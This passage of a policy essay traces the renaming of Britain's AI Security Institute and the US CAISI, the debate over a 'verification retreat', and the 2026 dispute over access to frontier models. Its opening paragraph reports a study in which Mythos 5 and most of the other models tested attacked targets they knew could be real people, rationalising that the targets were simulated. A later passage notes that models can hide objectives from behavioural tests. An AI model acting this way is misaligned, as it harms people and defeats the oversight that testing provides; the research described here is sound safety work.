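Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and gave the model increasing evidence that its target was a real person. The model would agree, when asked directly, that an attack would do harm, but it usually attacked anyway when left to continue the task, often after persuading itself on poor grounds that the target was simulated. Most of the other models they tried also attacked in situations where they recognised the harm when asked.

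Nobody had told Mythos 5 to attack those people, so the incident was close to what the Center for AI Policy had feared a security institute would ignore. It happened during a test of cyber abilities, the institute's most conventional security work, and the institute's alignment researchers then investigated it. Security and alignment are harder to separate in research than in a public announcement. The incident also exposed weaknesses in the institute's precautions, and its staff have since worked on containing and monitoring models during tests.

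By the end of the year, the Prime Minister was speaking publicly about loss of control. UK AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) was dated 29 November, and the government published it the next day. Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) records that Burnham read parts of it aloud to a committee of MPs, including a warning that AI companies "are now using AI to build their next models". The institute considered it highly uncertain whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involved. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems.

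### The argument that verification has retreated

Some researchers still count the renaming as a step backwards. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes it as part of a "verification retreat". The paper's institutional evidence consists of name changes. Britain's institute changed its title, the American one became CAISI, and the international summits went from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi. The paper cites no cuts to budgets, staff or tests. It credits the British institute with helping to expand testing before release, and it calls its claim about the overall trend qualitative.

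They also word the claim carefully, arguing that checking for catastrophic risk before release is losing its place as "the dominant public frame". The early news stories support this, since several journalists took the new name to mean that the institute had given up on runaway AI. But "retreat" does not describe the institute's research well, given the alignment fund and the sabotage tests.

Seth and Sankarapu's main argument is about the tests, and it would apply whatever the institute was called. Most tests observe what a model does. A model that hides an objective throughout a test leaves the same record as a model without that objective, so good behaviour cannot prove that the objective is absent. Souly and colleagues had acknowledged this limit in April.

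As a remedy, Seth and Sankarapu propose looking inside the model as well, for instance with linear probes, which are simple statistical tools that try to detect deception from a model's internal activity. The institute's agenda had included research on such probes a year earlier. But outside testers seldom get the access they need to do this with the most advanced models, and the methods are immature.

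Their paper also rates behavioural tests as sufficient for measuring bias but insufficient for ruling out hidden objectives or deception. In February 2025, then, the institute dropped bias but kept working on hidden objectives and deception, which its usual behavioural tests cannot rule out.

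## Was Britain following the United States?

Most journalists who offered a motive for the new name thought the British government wanted to please Donald Trump, who had returned to the White House on 20 January 2025. Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer that the change should be seen primarily "as the UK attempting to suck up to Trump". Meyer wrote in Fortune that it appeared to be part of a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump, and Bloomberg Law reported that Britain was reshaping its approach "to better align with the US". The Stack's *UK gov takes a sharp right on AI governance* added that the move put Britain at odds with the European Union. Axios was more cautious, reporting the new name alongside Trump's move away from safety without stating a connection.

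Axios quoted its sources on the new name but not on the reason for it, and neither Fortune nor Transformer quoted anyone in government who gave this motive. The explanation was an inference from circumstances, some of which are much better evidence than others.

### Signs of alignment

Kyle announced the new name three days after Vance's speech at the Paris summit, where Britain and the United States both refused to sign the declaration. Meyer was more surprised by Britain's refusal than by the American one, which he thought was predictable because the declaration referred to inclusive AI and digital divides, and the Trump administration opposed diversity programmes.

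Kyle's language also resembled Vance's. In Munich, Kyle said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", and ten days later he told Parliament that American companies had "led the way in taking security risks seriously". But in Munich he also said that Britain could not enjoy AI's benefits unless it mitigated the risks, whereas Vance had told the summit that he was there to talk about opportunity rather than safety.

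The delay to Britain's AI bill is stronger evidence. Before the renaming, the government was still promising Parliament "binding requirements" on the companies that build the most powerful systems, and a stronger role for the institute. Kyle told *The Times* he was confident that Trump would not oppose compulsory testing, according to Transformer. *'No hard proposals' UK bill was delayed by Trump re-election* (Courea, 2025), published in the Guardian on 25 February, reported that ministers had delayed the bill as they sought to align themselves with Trump's administration. They had first meant to publish it before Christmas, but three Labour sources who knew the plans now did not expect it before the summer.

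Onwurah suspected the same motive. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that her committee asked the science minister, Patrick Vallance, whether the lack of a bill was a response to criticism of Europe by Vance and Elon Musk. Kyle's department insisted that it still intended to legislate, but there was no bill as of October 2026. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes Narayan, the AI minister, as saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, a claim that a lawyer at the firm CMS called an overstatement.

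These Labour sources were talking about the bill, not the institute's name, but their comments make the journalists' explanation more plausible. A government that would delay a law to suit Washington would probably also change one word in an institute's name for the same reason.

### What Trump cannot explain

The institute was testing for weapons and cyber abilities in 2023, and its research had begun to move away from bias by February 2024, when Sunak was still Prime Minister and Trump was out of office. Hashim qualified his verdict with the words "this predates Trump".

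Vance's speech is also unlikely to have prompted the renaming. Kyle announced the new name together with the criminal misuse team and the Anthropic agreement, and officials could hardly have arranged all of that in the three days after the speech. They would have had enough time after Trump's election the previous November.

Britain also moved first, renaming its institute in February 2025, almost four months before the United States. At the time, it was not obvious that the American institute would be renamed. Hashim noted that week that the American institute had just chosen Scale AI as its first authorised outside evaluator. He took this as a good sign for the institute, because a former Scale executive was helping to write Trump's AI policy.

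British officials could still have guessed where US policy was heading. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, had sponsored a bill to establish a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, and Axios described the bill as part of an effort in Congress to rename the US AI Safety Institute. The bill was bipartisan and got through committee in 2024, while Joe Biden was president, so the wish to drop "safety" predated Trump's second term and was not confined to his supporters. Obernolte planned to reintroduce the bill in 2025.

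In the week of the British announcement, Transformer quoted Obernolte on which dangers deserved attention. He named biological weapons, cyber theft and fraud, and hacking that endangers national security. The UK government press release listed much the same risks, plus child sexual abuse. Ministers may have chosen risks that Republicans would accept, but the institute had been studying most of them since its first months, so the list would probably have looked similar if Trump had lost.

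### How the American institute became CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute originated in an executive order that Biden signed in 2023, according to MeriTalk's report on the American renaming. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency of the Commerce Department. Trump rescinded the order when he returned to office, but the institute survived.

Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the US AI Safety Institute, announced her departure in early February 2025. NIST's director had left at the start of the year. On 19 February, five days after Kyle's speech, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) reports that the cuts were aimed at people still on probation, typically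 in their first year. Most of the AI institute's staff were in this group.

American campaigners were already changing their vocabulary, as Hashim had predicted, and argued against the cuts in terms the administration might accept. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, said that eliminating the institute would not make American companies more competitive. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the cuts "a gift to China". Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy warned that the country would lose the "eyes and ears" it needed to spot nuclear and biological risks. Tech Brew reported similar arguments from other safety groups that week.

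Rachovitsa recorded that NIST also instructed scientists who worked with the institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. Telling outside researchers which subjects to leave out went further than Britain's website edits, which changed how AISI described its own work.

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained about censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but most of the work the statement assigned to CAISI concerned national security. The centre would test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and look for backdoors and foreign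 influence in adversaries' systems. It would also be the industry's main point of contact in government.

Both governments kept testing for weapons and cyber risks, but Lutnick did not mention bias or loss of control. Kyle had mentioned loss of control, and had brought up bias only to say that the institute's work did not centre on it. Lutnick also gave CAISI the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The testing law Kyle had promised could have fit that description.

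American commentators disagreed about how much had changed. MeriTalk understood Lutnick to mean that the centre would not abandon safety concerns. Paulo Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece listed by the Harvard Kennedy School on 3 July, argued that the new name marked "a deeper change in national priorities". He described a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition "above all". Lutnick's statement supports much of this, but "above all" is slightly too strong, because the centre would still test commercial models for dangerous abilities.

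In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025), Serena Oduro of Data & Society, a research group that studies technology's social effects, was more concerned about who would have a say. The old US institute had promised to work with universities and civil society as well as companies, and she thought CAISI had dropped that promise to favour industry.

Her account also suggests that the American shift away from work on bias began under Biden. At the institute's first public workshop, in November 2023, NIST proposed a working group on society and technology. Oduro asked for every other group to cover bias and discrimination too. NIST did not agree, and later turned the society group into one on safety and security. Officials in both countries were therefore sidelining social harms before either institute changed its name.

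### The two bodies in late 2026

CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the "tiny" centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its staff were reporting to the White House. Euronews' *US-AI-Sicherheitszentrum CAISSI* (2026) gave a similar account the next day.

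Obernolte, who had tried to replace the institute, is now trying to protect its successor, CAISI. In June 2026 a House committee approved his bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise funding for it, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

The British institute has more money and staff than its US counterpart. Bloomberg describes it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

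| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | 2025: understand AI's most serious risks. November 2026: inform governments about those risks, and develop and test ways to reduce them | 2025: evaluate American and foreign AI, and help industry develop voluntary standards. June 2026: bill to put it into law clears a House committee |
| Risks named | 2025: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud, child sexual abuse. 2026: also alignment, control, human influence and societal resilience | 2025: cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, backdoors and foreign influence. By November 2026 it had stopped publishing research that might show a wider list |
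| Bias | 2025: "will not focus on" it. November 2026: absent from its examples of research areas | 2025: absent from Lutnick's statement; NIST removes "AI fairness" from partners' expected skills. No published work by November 2026 to suggest a return |
| Loss of control | In Kyle's 2025 speech; by 2026, dedicated teams, tests and a £27 million alignment fund | Absent from Lutnick's statement; research no longer public by November 2026 |
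| Regulation at home | Ministers promised binding rules in early 2025; no frontier AI bill by October 2026 | Voluntary standards in 2025; in October 2026 a White House task force said developers must report security incidents |
| Regulation abroad | In autumn 2026 the Prime Minister sought a global code | From 2025, told to resist "burdensome" foreign rules; in October 2026 Trump still favoured self-regulation |
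| Role towards industry | Tests models by voluntary agreement, still without legal powers in November 2026; OpenAI and Anthropic back its alignment fund | From 2025, industry's main contact in government, with voluntary testing agreements; by November 2026 its staff report to the White House |
| Staff and budget | Over 100 technical staff in October 2026; best-funded body of its kind | "Tiny" and without a permanent head in November 2026; bill to authorise funding not yet law |
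| Work published since | Research agenda, trends report, sabotage tests and an investigation of Mythos 5 | Had stopped publishing research by November 2026 |

The two governments used similar language in 2025, but their institutes have since diverged. Britain has put millions of pounds into research on loss of control, a subject Lutnick left out. It would not have done so if it had simply been following the United States.

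AISI and CAISI have both recently moved closer to the head of government. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) dated AISI's move to the Cabinet Office to 21 July. British ministers announced the move as part of a wider reorganisation, whereas reporters discovered that CAISI's staff were answering to the White House, an arrangement that raised concerns about the centre's independence.

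Evaluators in several countries, including the United States, run their tests with Inspect, free software from the British institute, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

### A new name for the international network

The United States and Britain worked together to try to rename the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which institutes from several countries had launched in San Francisco in November 2024 to share methods and jointly test models. They proposed the new name after Britain renamed its own institute, but the proposal failed, according to Rachovitsa. The director of South Korea's institute responded to the tension by saying that its staff were doing science and that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

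This is some of the best evidence that Britain was aligned with the United States, because Britain was now trying to get other countries to drop the word "safety" as it had done itself. But the United States stayed away from the network's second and third joint testing exercises, while Britain helped to lead both.

The network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The new name includes neither "safety" nor "security".

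### Seventeen days in autumn 2026

Ministers may have hoped that friendlier language would protect the institute's access to American models, and autumn 2026 was the first serious test of whether it would. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Earlier in the year, according to Bloomberg, it had also stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

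In September Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, announcing that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use it. Then, on 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Trump had met Burnham in New York the same day.

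A senior American official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure US systems before companies shared the models with partners. The official said the administration did this with every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

The White House soon reversed its decision. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share unreleased models with AISI, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The institute may have waited longer for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was already withholding it before the first report.

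*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed the Telegraph's account that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal behind the scenes. But the White House was also becoming more concerned about AI risks. On 5 October it gave a new task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Four days later the task force said that developers must report security incidents. It is hard to tell how much Narayan's lobbying contributed to the reversal.

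Alignment with Washington did not secure British access. Britain had changed the institute's name, refused to sign the Paris declaration and delayed its AI bill, but the White House still put American testers first. Britain regained access without realigning with Washington. By October Burnham was publicly seeking common international safety standards, while Trump wanted American developers largely to police themselves.

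The new name may still have helped before then. American companies kept sharing models with AISI for about a year and a half after Kyle's speech, and nobody can say whether the White House would have intervened sooner if the institute had kept "Safety" in its name. However, the companies had shared models with the institute under its old name, when Biden was president, so they may have continued because they found the tests useful.

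AISI still has no legal power to demand a model. Kyle's proposed testing law might not have resolved a conflict between British law and a White House request, but without it Narayan had to rely on persuasion.
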